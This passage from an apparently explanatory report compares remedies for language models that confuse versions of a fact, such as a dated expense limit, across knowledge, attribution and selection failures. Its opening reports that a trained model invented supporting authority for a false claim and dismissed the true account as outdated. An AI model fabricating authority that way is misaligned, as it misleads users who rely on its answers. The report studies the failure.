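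The same readiness would be dangerous if the supplied text were out of date. In one response, the trained model invented supporting authority for a false claim and dismissed the true account as outdated. An assistant trained this way might confidently defend the $50 limit for a March 2026 dinner if someone had put the 2024 edition in the tag.

### Which failure each remedy addresses

The table sorts the remedies by the three ways a model can go wrong. "Untested" means the experiments described above did not cover the point.

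| Remedy | Not knowing a version | Not attributing it | Not selecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-aware training | No | Yes, for separate documents | Untested |
| Dates in training text | No | Probably | Untested; needs a date in the question |
| Editing weights | Adds one version | No | Always favours that version |
| Unlearning | No | No | Suppresses one version |
| Version-aware search | Supplies the text | Yes, through labels | Yes, if the question identifies the version |
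| Date filter | Supplies the text | Yes, through labels | Only if the relevant date is clear |
| SleepGate | No | No | Favours the latest text |
| Training to accept supplied facts | Makes supplied text more effective | Can make it worse | Favours whatever text it gets |

For missing knowledge, version-aware search is the safest of these choices because it leaves the old versions available. Documentation in the prompt works the same way, though models didn't always follow it in the coding benchmarks. Editing makes more sense when a model has to work without search and one version is right for nearly all its users.

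Labels on retrieved passages are a more dependable way to attribute answers than citations from memory, and they take less work, since the system already has a record of where each passage came from. Source-aware training would mainly help when a model answers from its weights alone. Even then, in the best test result, the model cited the correct source for fewer than half of the questions it answered correctly.

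Selection is harder to fix because most of these methods require someone else to choose which calls to suppress, which date to put in the filter or which fact to put in the tag. Reminders leave the choice to the model and need only a sentence or two. Hints about retroactivity helped reasoning models apply old law, and an instruction beside the request led agents to check the current documentation. For the November dinner, the assistant's instructions could state that the limit depends on the date of the meal. A search filtered to that date would then find the $50 rule.
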